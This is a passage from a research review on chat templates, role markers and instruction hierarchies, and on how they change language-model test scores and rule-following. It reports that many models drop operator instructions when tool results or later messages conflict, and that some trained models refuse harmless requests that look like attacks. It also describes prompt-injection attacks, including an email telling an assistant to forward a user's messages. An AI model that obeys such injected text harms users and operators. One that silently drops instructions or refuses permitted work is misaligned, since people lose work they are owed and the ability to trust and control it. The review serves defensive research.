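| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.7% | 16.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.0% | 22.1% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 35.0% | 33.7% |

With prefilling, every reply contained a box. Accuracy rose in the four models that had often failed to write one, but not in the two Qwen2.5 models, which had rarely or never failed. Templates therefore lower some models' scores by many points when scoring requires a short answer in a fixed place, and a few prewritten characters can recover most of the loss.

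The wording and placement of the solved example also matter. In the first comparison, the example was in the same user message as the real problem. A second prompt made the example a separate exchange and shortened the request. Qwen3-32B scored 51.4% on this prompt with the template, compared with 34.8% on the original prompt in plain text. The other five models scored 0.4 to 6.1 points lower with the template than in plain text. The two prompts also differ in wording and scoring program, so the remaining losses may have nothing to do with the template. The improvement is consistent with Li and Ni's finding that examples work better as turns than as text.

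The token limit can change a score more than the template does. Without the template, Qwen3-32B solved 16.6% of the second-hardest group of problems with a limit of 50 tokens, 57.6% with 512 and 70.6% with 1,024. Repeating the first comparison with a limit of 1,024 tokens would show how much of the template's effect comes from replies being cut off.

### Gemma 3 in another model's format

Replacing the template can also raise scores. *CaLLM* (Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren, 2026) tested a compressed 4-bit version of the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B in its own chat format and in the Alpaca format, which marks the instruction and the response with plain headings. The other settings were the same.

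On TRACE-8, a set of eight varied tasks, the model averaged 0.31 in the Alpaca format and 0.21 in its own format, on a scale from 0 to 1. It did no better in its own format on any task. The gap was largest in code completion, science questions and two sets of maths questions, all of which need an answer in a particular form.

Celik and colleagues did not test the cause, but answer extraction is a plausible one. Even in the better format, Gemma scored only 0.05 and 0.07 on the two maths sets, which is so low that the scorer was probably marking some correct answers wrong. Five of the eight tasks use accuracy, which can depend on finding the answer in the reply, and the other three compare the reply's text with a reference. A conversational opening could lower either kind of score.

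On CITB-19, a set of 19 dialogue tasks scored by ROUGE-L, Gemma averaged 0.34 in the Alpaca format and 0.35 in its own. But in its own format, it lost 0.4 to 0.8 on tasks that involve writing text and gained about as much on tasks that involve choosing an answer. Two formats with nearly the same average can therefore suit quite different tasks. On TRACE-8, by contrast, Gemma had done worse on multiple-choice science questions in its own format, so together the results don't support a general rule that chat formats hurt short answers.

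### Finding a sentence in a long text

Long replies and misplaced answers are less of a problem in a search test, which looks for particular words anywhere in the reply. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in an unrelated text and asked a question about it. The score, called recall, was the share of the sentence's key words that appeared in the first 100 tokens of the reply. They ran 400 tests on each of eight tuned models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, varying the length of the text and the position of the sentence. They also tested the base versions.

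All eight tuned models had lower recall with the template than without it. Seven lost less than 5 points, and the other fell from 99.3% to 84.7%. That model's base version scored 100%, so the extra training accounts for less than 1 point of the difference and the template for nearly 15. The tuned model's recall fell further, to 72.0%, when the testers stopped supplying the opening words of the answer.

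Wang and colleagues propose that the template shifts attention away from the user's text and towards the assistant's. They measured this in an attention head they chose because it attended most to the user's text without the template. That choice biases the comparison, since a head picked for a high score in one condition will tend to score lower in the other. Attention to the user's text also fell in Llama 3 and Gemma 2, but both models still found the sentence every time at the lengths used for this measurement.

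Changing the attention directly is a better test. For selected heads, the researchers multiplied the attention to everything except the user's text by a number $\alpha$ below 1, then rescaled the total back to 1. If the user's text had half the attention and $\alpha$ were 0.5, its share would rise to two-thirds. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, this raised recall from 92.1% to 93.8%, compared with 95.8% without the template. This recovered a little under half of the loss, even though the researchers picked the best of six values of $\alpha$ on this same task. Scores fell slightly on DROP, a reading test that also requires arithmetic.

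The training data seem to matter more than the markers. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama-2-7B base model on three collections of conversations, using the same template each time. They also added a special token to training requests whose answers drew heavily on the user's text, and then added it to every test prompt.

| Training conversations | Recall, ordinary training | Recall, with the special token |
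|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 33.8% | 70.1% |
| WizardLM | 73.8% | 92.5% |
| UltraChat | 98.5% | 97.3% |

With ordinary training, recall differed by 65 points between the models trained on ShareGPT and UltraChat, although the base model, the template and the longest test text were the same. What a model learns to do after a marker therefore depends heavily on the training conversations that contain the marker. The researchers suggest that too few of those conversations require close reading. But by their measure, 23% of requests in WizardLM required close reading, compared with 18% in UltraChat, and the WizardLM model had lower recall even on shorter texts. In one case, the special token also lowered the ShareGPT model's score on MT-Bench, from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10.

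This retrieval problem was already small in most official models of 2024. In Eliav's 2026 tests, newer chat models rarely missed a fact in documents of up to about 64,000 tokens. All of those tests used a template, so a small effect may remain, but it no longer prevents models from finding a plainly stated fact at those lengths.

### How models describe themselves

The template has a different kind of effect on questions with no answer to extract. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight pairs of base and tuned models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, questions such as "What does it feel like to be you?". Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each reply contained a disclaimer ("I'm just a language model") and whether it described an inner experience ("I feel"). The table gives the average share of replies with each feature.

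| Reply contains | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| A claim of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

The template increased disclaimers and reduced claims of experience in all eight models. The extra training raised disclaimers by 24 points, and the template raised them by another 17. Training also raised claims of experience by 9.5 points, but the template lowered them by 14. Comparing only the base model and the tuned model with its template would show a small decline in claims of experience and hide the two larger effects behind it.

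Maczan calls the template a switch between two voices, but some of the plain-text replies may not be self-descriptions. Without an assistant marker, a model can continue a question about feelings with a poem or story whose narrator isn't the model. One of Gemma 2's plain-text replies began with "a ceaseless river of data" flowing through the speaker. The models also referred to themselves less without the template, scoring 1.27 on a scale from 0 to 2, versus 1.90 with it. Some replies may lack disclaimers only because the model wasn't talking about itself.

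To look for a cause inside the network, Maczan took three of the models and averaged the activations of a middle layer over text with disclaimers and over text without them. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's internal representation:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{disclaimer}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no disclaimer}}, \qquad h' = h \pm 2v$$

Here $h$ is the layer's activation at a token and $h'$ is the activation after the change. The program made this change at every token the model wrote. The table shows the share of replies with a disclaimer.

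| Model | Plain text | Plain text, $v$ added | Template | Template, $v$ added | Template, $v$ subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 70% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 65% |

Adding the direction to plain-text runs raised disclaimers to at least the level they reached with the template. This shows that the direction is sufficient to produce disclaimers, but not that the template works through it. Subtracting the direction while the template is on is a better test of that. Disclaimers then fell to about the plain-text level in Qwen and below it in Llama, but stayed 13 points above it in Gemma.

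Qwen's result is also hard to interpret because a random direction of the same size lowered its disclaimers by 25 points, more than the 10-point drop from subtracting $v$. The random direction had no meaningful effect on the other two models.

The template apparently affects disclaimers and claims of experience separately, and the two do not seem to be opposite ends of one scale. Their directions were weakly similar, with cosines of 0.17 to 0.44, whereas exact opposites would have a cosine of −1. Reducing disclaimers also left claims of experience mostly unchanged. Researchers who use a model's statements about itself as evidence of its inner states should at least report the format, since the same weights can produce quite different statements in different formats.

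### When training and use don't match

OpenAI's warning that gpt-oss needs its own format suggests that a model should be used in the format its developers trained it on. The maths and Gemma results are exceptions. A likely reason is that the template brings out the behaviour that training paired with it, usually a helpful explanation, which doesn't suit a test that requires only a number. Base models also learn from large amounts of plain text, so removing the template from a tuned model leaves a format it was trained on before chat training. None of these experiments tested gpt-oss, whose replies also need a channel that plain text doesn't provide.

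Testing a model with prompts like those it was trained on can also make it look better than it is. UltraChat builds some of its conversations from fixed prompts similar to those in Wang and colleagues' reading tests. Wang and colleagues therefore gave models trained on UltraChat a simpler prompt, so that familiarity with the wording would not raise their scores.

Using different prompts in fine-tuning and deployment can sometimes help a chat model stay safe. Fine-tuning on harmless material, such as maths problems, can make a chat model more willing to help with harmful requests. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2-Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed safer if developers left the safety instructions out of the prompt during fine-tuning and restored them when the model was in use. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning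 changes behaviour most in the format it uses, so a different format preserves more of the earlier safety training. These models are old, and the finding concerns the text of the safety instructions more than the role markers, so it does not justify changing a model's template.

### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

The fair format for comparing a base model with its tuned version depends on the purpose. To find out what the extra training did to the weights, a tester should run both models on the same plain text. To choose a model for a product, the tester should use each in the format that suits it best, because users will interact with the model and its format together. Neither result can replace the other. If the tuned model does worse with its template than the base model does in plain text, the training may have removed an ability, or the template may only be hiding it.

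Running the tuned model in both formats separates these possibilities if the scoring doesn't favour either one. Replies must be long enough to reach an answer, and the scorer must recognise that answer inside a sentence. Using the same text in both formats doesn't make the comparison neutral, because a prompt that ends with "Label:" suits a model that continues text.

Scoring fixed replies avoids some of these problems. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, uses pairs of replies, one of which a person or another judge has preferred. The measure is how often the model gives the preferred reply a higher score:

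$$A = P\left[S(x, y^{+}) > S(x, y^{-})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^{+}$ is the preferred reply, $y^{-}$ is the rejected reply, and $S$ is the average log-probability per token. In tests on Qwen2.5 models, agreement rose with instruction tuning. The model generates no text, so a token limit can't cut off a reply and the scorer can't miss an answer. But the prompt still needs a format, and a reply that is likely after an assistant marker may be unlikely after plain text, so the tuned model still needs a score in each format.

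## Does an instruction carry more weight in the system message?

Developers intend an instruction to carry more weight in the system message, but in most models researchers have tested, the role alone adds little. When nothing contradicts the instruction, moving it into the system message can help or hurt, often by only a few points. When a later message contradicts it, many models follow the later message. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by role, and they do better in such conflicts but still often follow the wrong instruction.

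### The intended ranking

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ranking system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own earlier replies, and finally tool outputs. Their main concern was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model processes. For example, an email in a user's inbox might tell an email assistant to forward every message to a stranger.

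The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If the system message sets up a chatbot that sells cars and the user asks it to speak Spanish, it should comply. If the user tells it to sell a car for $1, it should ignore that instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, has more levels:

| Level | Source of the instructions |
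|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules |
| System | OpenAI's adjustable rules and system messages |
| Developer | the company that builds a product on the model |
| User | the person using the product |
| Guideline | defaults that context can override |
| No authority | assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text |

In this scheme, only OpenAI writes system messages, and companies that build on the model write developer messages. Most studies use "system message" for both. When two instructions are at the same level, the later one replaces the earlier one. Assistant messages have no authority, so a prewritten assistant turn should never override a user's instruction, but Camassa and Shiller found that it often does.

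An October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec groups the rules under five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this version also has an updated chain of command. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar overall.

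Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking as a rule that narrows down the permitted replies one role at a time:

$$F_k = \begin{cases} F_{k-1} \cap S_k & \text{when some reply is in both sets} \\ F_{k-1} & \text{when none is} \end{cases}$$

Here $F_{k-1}$ is the set of replies that the higher-ranked roles allow, $S_k$ is the set that satisfies role $k$, and $F_k$ is the set still allowed after that role. Suppose the support-email company's system message requires a one-word reply. If the user asks for French, the model should reply with a single French word, which satisfies both. If the user asks for three paragraphs, no reply satisfies both, so the model should ignore the user's request. If the user asks for three paragraphs in French, the formula as written would discard the request for French too. Guo and colleagues explain that a model should ignore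 only the conflicting instruction, so the rule presumably applies to each instruction separately.

### Advice before and after a question

In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) put the same note in three places in a prompt to separate the effect of a message's role from that of its position. The note gave a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, for example "Note from the session organiser: The answer is B." Ni tested Qwen3.5-27B on 300 questions that it had answered correctly in all seven trial runs.

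The note appeared at the end of the system message, at the start of the user message, or in the user message after the answer options. The first two places differ in role but not in position relative to the question, while the last two differ only in position. If $e$ is the share of wrong answers, the two effects are:

$$\text{channel effect} = e_{\text{system}} - e_{\text{before}}, \qquad \text{placement effect} = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}$$

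Ni uses "channel" to mean the kind of message that contains the text. "Before" and "after" are the two places in the user message. The table shows the share of wrong answers, with approximate figures calculated from the effects Ni reports.

| Note | End of system message | Start of user message | After the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 10.9% | about 14% | 21.7% |
| Wrong answer with a persuasive false argument | about 62% | 67.2% | 40.4% |

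The claim was slightly less persuasive in the system message, with a channel effect of −3.4 points for the note alone and −5.6 points with the argument. The note alone did the most harm just before the model answered, with a placement effect of −7.8 points. When the argument was included, the placement effect was +27.3 points, and the most harm came from placing the text before the model had read the question.

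A researcher who compared only the system message with the end of the user message would have found a difference of about 11 points for the bare note, and might have attributed all of it to role, which accounts for only about a third. But the paper's title fits the results for the argument better than those for the bare note, where position mattered only about twice as much as role.

The wording of the note also mattered more than its chat role. Attributing the note to an authority instead of another participant raised the error rate by about 10 points for the bare note and 25 for the note with the argument. Confident wording raised it by 16 and 27 points, respectively, compared with hedged wording.

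Ni also compared the assistant and user roles, using questions that the model got right only some of the time. A correct answer the model had given earlier, with its reasoning, was placed in the prompt before the misleading note. Compared with the note alone, this text reduced the note's effect by 22.3 points when it appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and by 22.2 points when the user message quoted it as another participant's solution. The data can't rule out a 5-point difference between the roles, but most of the reduction came from the text rather than its role.

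These results cover one model, and models differ greatly in how easily a note misleads them. Ni cites another study in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of this model's correct answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The notes also made claims about answers rather than giving instructions, and a model could reasonably treat the two differently.

### Instructions that nothing contradicts

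*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models with formatting rules and a request in one user message, then moved the rules to the system message without adding any conflicting instructions. Average compliance across six models fell from 85.9% to 83.5%. GPT-4o's compliance hardly changed, while Claude 3 Sonnet's fell from 83.9% to 73.7%. Adding an earlier exchange between the rules and the request lowered the average further, to 79.6%.

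Separating the roles also helped Claude 3 Sonnet guard a password, a task in which it had to grant access only to users who entered the password correctly. Its scores on the two versions of this task rose from about 86% to 97% when the rules were in the system message instead of in the same message as the user's attempt.

The largest drop was on a tool-use task. Llama-3.1-70B scored 89.0% on it when everything was in a single user message, but 20.3% when the tool's output was in a separate tool message. This task accounts for more than half of the model's average loss from separating the roles.

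The effect of the role depends on the model and the task, as it did in Eliav's 2026 test of long lists of rules. Cobbina and Zhou found that moving demonstrations from the end of the system message to the start of the user message made little difference on average.

### When the user contradicts the system message

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test, in which the system and user messages conflict. It combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules, such as all capitals against all lower case, or at least ten sentences against fewer than five. The system message contained one rule from a pair, and the user message contained the task and the other rule. Each combination was tested with the rules both ways round, which gave 1,200 prompts.

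The table shows how often each model's replies satisfied the system rule. In the last column, the system message added that the model must always follow this rule.

| Model | One rule, no rival | System rule with a rival | With added emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
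| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

All six models usually followed a rule when no other rule conflicted with it, so inability to follow the rules explains little of the failure. The two OpenAI models did best, and Geng and colleagues attribute this to training on the hierarchy. With longer and more realistic prompts, Claude's score without the added emphasis rose to 41.0% and GPT-4o's fell to 35.8%.

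The models rarely mentioned the conflict, with rates ranging from 0.1% of replies for Qwen to 20.3% for the larger Llama model. Of the GPT-4o replies that mentioned it, 0.7% followed only the user's rule, but about half followed neither rule.

Zhang and colleagues found similar failures on a wider range of tasks in *IHEval*. It has 3,538 examples in nine tasks, which cover formatting, password protection, tool use, and language tasks such as translation. The table compares scores when a lower-ranked message contradicts a higher-ranked one with scores when everything is in one user message and nothing conflicts.

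| Model | One message, no conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 87.6% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.6% | 44.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9% | 30.7% |
| Mistral Large | 87.5% | 29.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.3% | 14.0% |

Compliance depended on where the contradiction appeared. In the two-turn formatting task, it averaged 59.5% when only the first turn contradicted the system message and 17.7% when the latest user message did too. Forceful wording also increased compliance with whichever instruction used it, although the ranking of instructions depends only on their source.

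Neither study shows that the models ignore roles. In both, the higher-ranked instruction usually came first and the conflicting one came later, closer to the reply. A model that gave some weight to roles but more to recent text would also fail these tests.

### Does it help to state the ranking?

Zhang and colleagues added a paragraph to the system message that listed the four levels and told the model to follow the highest one when messages conflicted. This brought no notable improvement. Llama-3.1-70B's average rose from 14.0% to 17.1%, while GPT-4o's score on the tool-use tasks fell from 63.2% to 56.0%. Wallace and colleagues had also tried stating the ranking in the system message, and found that training the model to follow it worked far better.

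Geng and colleagues got much larger gains by labelling the two rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and telling the model which to prefer. For Llama-3.1-70B, compliance with the preferred rule rose from 14.2% to 75.8% when this guidance was in the system message and to 79.7% when it was in the user message. Without the labels, the guidance raised compliance to only 33.0% in the system message and 37.4% in the user message.

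These models could therefore follow a stated preference between two labelled rules. A general ranking of roles requires an extra step, because the model has to work out which role each instruction came from. That would explain why the general ranking helped less, though the two studies used different tasks.

### Five instructions about one name

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, built the WhoWins benchmark to measure how much an instruction's position, role or label affects whether a model follows it over a conflicting one. A label is a line of text that names the instruction's source, such as "Operator policy for this deployment." The benchmark keeps the wording of each instruction fixed and changes only how it reaches the model.

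It has 1,080 scenarios of five kinds, in which a model must choose a tool, a place to write a file, an output format, the order of three steps, or whether to refuse an action. Each scenario has up to five instructions that no single reply can satisfy together. In one, the model has to write the data that a program returns about an account, and the instructions disagree on how to write the name of each field:

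| Source | Message | Required style | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's policy | system | camelCase | `accountId` |
| Repository configuration | same system message | PascalCase | `AccountId` |
| User | user | kebab-case | `account-id` |
| Result of a tool call | tool | SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE | `ACCOUNT_ID` |
| Saved note from an earlier session | user, with a label | snake_case | `account_id` |

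The messages arrive in this order, with the task between the tool result and the saved note. The style of the field names shows which instruction the model followed, so a program can score the reply without a judge. Under the intended ranking, the model should use one of the two styles in the system message. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, read the configuration through the tool again and wrote its fields in the tool's style, even though the tool is the lowest-ranked source. The second read may have made the tool's instruction the most recent one in the conversation.

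One trial can't show whether the model responded to the source, the position or the style itself. Laddha and colleagues therefore rotated the styles among the sources and varied the message order. They tested 14 open-weight models, from 0.6 to 122 billion parameters, and ran the Qwen models both with and without reasoning. This gave 26 configurations and 1,887,356 scored replies.

### Order within and between messages

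The table gives the range across the configurations in each family. Unless otherwise stated, the percentages from WhoWins cover only replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

| Measure | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line wins, both in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First line wins, in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Later of two user, tool or memory lines wins | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
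| Operator's line, sent first, beats a later line | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63% and 76% |

The first two rows compare the user's line with the saved note. When both were in one message, the first of the two won 72% to 95% of the time. Splitting them between two messages lowered that share by 20 to 61 percentage points. Results from studies that put two conflicting rules in one message may therefore not hold when the rules are spread over a conversation.

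Both lines were in user messages. gpt-oss strongly favoured the first line when they were in the same message and showed little preference when they were in separate messages. Neither result fits OpenAI's rule that the later of two equally ranked instructions should win. OpenAI wrote that rule for the models behind its products, so it may not have trained gpt-oss on it. The rule also refers mainly to later messages, so how it applies to two lines in one message is less clear.

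The position of the task also matters. Qwen 3 followed the later of two conflicting lines 17 to 29 points less often when both came before the task than when at least one came after it. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a line after the task may look like a correction to it.

In every configuration, the Qwen models followed the operator's line in the system message in less than half of its conflicts with a later line. Qwen 3 followed it less often than an early line from the user, a tool or memory. gpt-oss-120b followed the operator's line 76% of the time, while the similarly sized Qwen3.5-122B followed it 35% of the time without reasoning and 37% with reasoning. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. This probably explains much of the difference, although the two model families also use different chat formats.

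The gpt-oss figures leave out many replies in which the model took no action. When those replies are included, the larger model followed the operator's instruction in 51% of replies and the smaller one in 35%. It is fair to say that gpt-oss follows the developer message when it acts, but an operator who needs the policy carried out would see that happen much less often.

The ranking also puts users above tools, which matters for prompt injection. When user and tool instructions conflicted, the two gpt-oss models followed the user 77% and 69% of the time and otherwise followed the tool, which has the least authority.

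### The same words in a user message

To isolate the effect of the role, Laddha and colleagues put the operator's line first, either in the system message or in a user message. The wording was identical, including the label. On gpt-oss, they used the developer message instead of the system message. In the tool and file-writing tasks, the system or developer message did worse than the user message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points on Qwen 3, 9 to 30 on Qwen 3.5 and 11 to 14 on gpt-oss.

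This surprising result may not be an effect of the role. All three chat formats put the descriptions of the available tools in the system or developer message, beside the operator's line. The labelled copy comes after them in its own message. The tool descriptions might draw attention away from the operator's line, or the copy might benefit from being later.

The drop did not appear in any configuration of the format tasks, which offer no tools. The tool descriptions could therefore explain the drop, but so could the difference between choosing a format and choosing an action. A good next test would be to add unused tools to the format tasks. If the drop then appeared, the tool descriptions would be the likely cause.

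Outside the tool and file tasks, the developer role helped on gpt-oss, by 11 to 14 points in format tasks and 19 to 26 in ordering and refusal tasks. When the operator's line came last, the models followed it in 88% of conflicts if it was in a developer message, compared with 54% and 63% if it was labelled text in a user message. So these models give weight to the role itself, at least outside the tool and file tasks.

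Moving the real system or developer message to the end raised the operator's wins by 20 to 48 points on Qwen 3 and 12 to 20 on gpt-oss. Even so, on Qwen 3 the late message won a majority in only 3 of the 10 configurations. Developers can't use this method with Qwen 3.5 because its chat template rejects a system message that isn't first. A model that favours late text is also more likely to follow an instruction that an attacker hid in a tool result.

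WhoWins covers only models that Laddha and colleagues could run themselves, because hosted services can add system prompts and process inputs in ways that researchers can't see. The results therefore don't show how closed models, including the leading commercial ones, resolve these conflicts. Most of the instructions are also single lines. When the researchers placed them in realistic text, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words, gpt-oss followed the operator's line over the conflicting one 15 to 30 points less often. The Qwen models followed it more often in some cases and less often in others.

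### More than two instructions

Many tests of the hierarchy compare two sources at a time, but an agent may receive conflicting instructions from four or five. Under a classic model of choice by the psychologist Duncan Luce, results for pairs would be enough to predict larger conflicts. Each source $i$ has a fixed strength $v_i$, and its chance of winning among a set of sources $S$ is:

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}$$

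For example, suppose a model follows the user over the operator in three out of four conflicts, and a tool over the operator in two out of three. The strengths are then 3 for the user, 2 for the tool and 1 for the operator, so we would expect the model to follow the user in half of the conflicts among all three.

Laddha and colleagues fitted models of this kind to conflicts between pairs of instructions, then used them to predict conflicts among three and five instructions. Adding a strength for each source to a model based on position improved the predictions for both gpt-oss models and in 10 of 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations, but in only 3 of 10 for Qwen 3. This fits the other evidence that Qwen 3 responds mainly to order. Including whether each line came before or after the task improved the predictions in all 26 configurations.

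The outcome of a conflict was still hard to predict. Even predictions based on how often the model had followed each source, for a given set and order of sources, were correct for only 44% to 70% of replies. Testing a conflict once therefore tells a developer little about what the model will usually do.

### Rankings written into the prompt

Another WhoWins experiment numbered each instruction and told the model that the lower number wins. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning followed this rule in 98.5% of the replies that chose an instruction. The same model, also with reasoning, followed an operator's instruction in the system message only 34.7% of the time when a conflicting instruction came later. The model can apply a ranking that the prompt states, but it doesn't rank the system role highly by default.

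This agrees with the large gains from labelled rules in *Control Illusion*. It also raises the possibility that stating that system messages take priority would help newer reasoning models more than it helped the models in *IHEval*. WhoWins doesn't test this, because it attaches a number to each instruction regardless of role.

Reasoning helped most Qwen models follow the numerical ranking of instructions. For Qwen3.5-122B, it raised the share of replies that did so from 75.7% to 95.4%. These figures exclude replies that followed no instruction at all. When those replies count as failures, the share for Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning falls from 98.5% to 87.1%, and none of the 26 configurations obeyed even a two-level ranking 95% of the time. Users would seldom find out that a model had dropped an instruction, since at most 2.9% of replies in the two-way conflicts mentioned or hedged about the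 disagreement.

### Training models to keep the ranking

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different priority levels, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-priority one. The training improved resistance to attacks by up to 63%, with the largest gain in protecting the system message. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training, by over 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks.

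The training made the model more likely to refuse some harmless requests that looked like attacks. A model can score well on tests of conflicting instructions by refusing whenever it sees a word such as "password", so a useful test must also include requests that the model should answer.

Guo and colleagues addressed this problem when they trained GPT-5-Mini in 2026. They wrote simple high-ranked rules that a program can check, such as a ban on revealing a PIN. A second model wrote lower-ranked messages to try to make GPT-5-Mini break these rules, and adjusted the messages after seeing which attempts worked. GPT-5-Mini received a reward when its reply still obeyed the rule. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and GPT-5-Mini received no reward for refusing those.

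Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. These are some of the individual results:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| System against developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

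Human testers, who could keep revising their attacks and earned bonuses for success, broke the original model's rules in 36.2% of tasks and the trained model's in 11.7%. This is stronger evidence than results on a fixed set of attacks, which a model may resist only because they resemble its training data. The trained model was still not secure. When Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack it, that model's success rate gradually rose.

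Leaving the harmless requests out of training raised average robustness slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered the score for answering harmless requests from 95.0% to 83.1%. Even with them included, the trained model's ordinary chat replies became somewhat less popular, as the last row of the table shows.

Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, propose training models to follow a five-level instruction hierarchy, with larger penalties for more serious violations. They argue that ignoring a platform's safety rule is worse than ignoring a minor rule.

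Training on ordinary conversations could teach a model to favor the first message regardless of its role, because the higher-ranked message usually comes first. The gpt-oss results suggest that this isn't the full explanation, since the model followed the developer message even more often when it came last. The question is open for GPT-5-Mini because the reported tests don't vary role and position separately. Running the WhoWins comparisons on GPT-5-Mini before and after its training would show whether it learned to favor the higher-ranked role or the first position.

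## How does a model tell whose words it is reading?

A model can tell the source of text from its role markers, its position in the prompt and its writing style. The same sentence can have very different effects in different roles, but the markers are only part of the reason. Nearly half of the open models in one 2026 study showed no internal signal that set their own messages apart. Training a model to respect roles can teach it to rely on position or wording instead.

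### One wrong sum in different roles

Chen and colleagues asked models to check reasoning that contained a planted error, such as "5 × 16 = 96". In one condition, the error appeared only in the model's own reasoning. The other four conditions repeated it in a user message, a user message beginning with "Wait,", a tool message, or a system message with "memory" tags. The table shows how often models named and rejected the error, with 30 problems per row. It omits the "Wait," condition and Gemma-3, whose template dropped the tool message.

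| Model and task | Own reasoning only | User | Tool | System, "memory" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0.0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Phi-4-14B, maths | 20.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, maths | 53.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 83.3% |
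| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, maths | 66.7% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 90.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, maths | 76.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ordering puzzles | 0.0% | 80.0% | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0.0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice logic | 66.7% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

At least one outside role raised the rate significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. The exceptions were gpt-oss-20b and the multiple-choice problems, where the rate was already high. The system message usually worked best in maths, while the user message worked best in the ordering puzzles.

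Despite the low rates of explicit correction, Qwen2.5-72B gave the right final answer 76.7% of the time when the error was only in its own reasoning, compared with 80.0% when the system message repeated the error. It often worked out the correct value without mentioning the wrong one. Warning the model that its earlier arithmetic might be wrong lowered the rate of explicit correction from 16.7% to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that models can check a claim in their own reasoning but have not learned to treat it as a separate statement that they can reject. The study kept only problems on which the model had failed to correct the error unprompted, so the rates don't show how common the failure is in ordinary use.

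The system role itself may add little. Putting Qwen's copy of the error in plain brackets raised the rate to 33.3%, and a meaningless tag with no role raised it to 40.0%. Both rates are higher than the 30.0% for a system message with a nonsense tag.

In another test, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim as its final answer about 83% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning. When the claim came from an outside role, the model did so at most 3.3% of the time, the same as with no planted claim. This resistance depended on the surrounding instructions, since adding one sentence that told the model to treat the "memory" as true without verifying it raised the rate to 70%.

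### False documents from the user or the assistant

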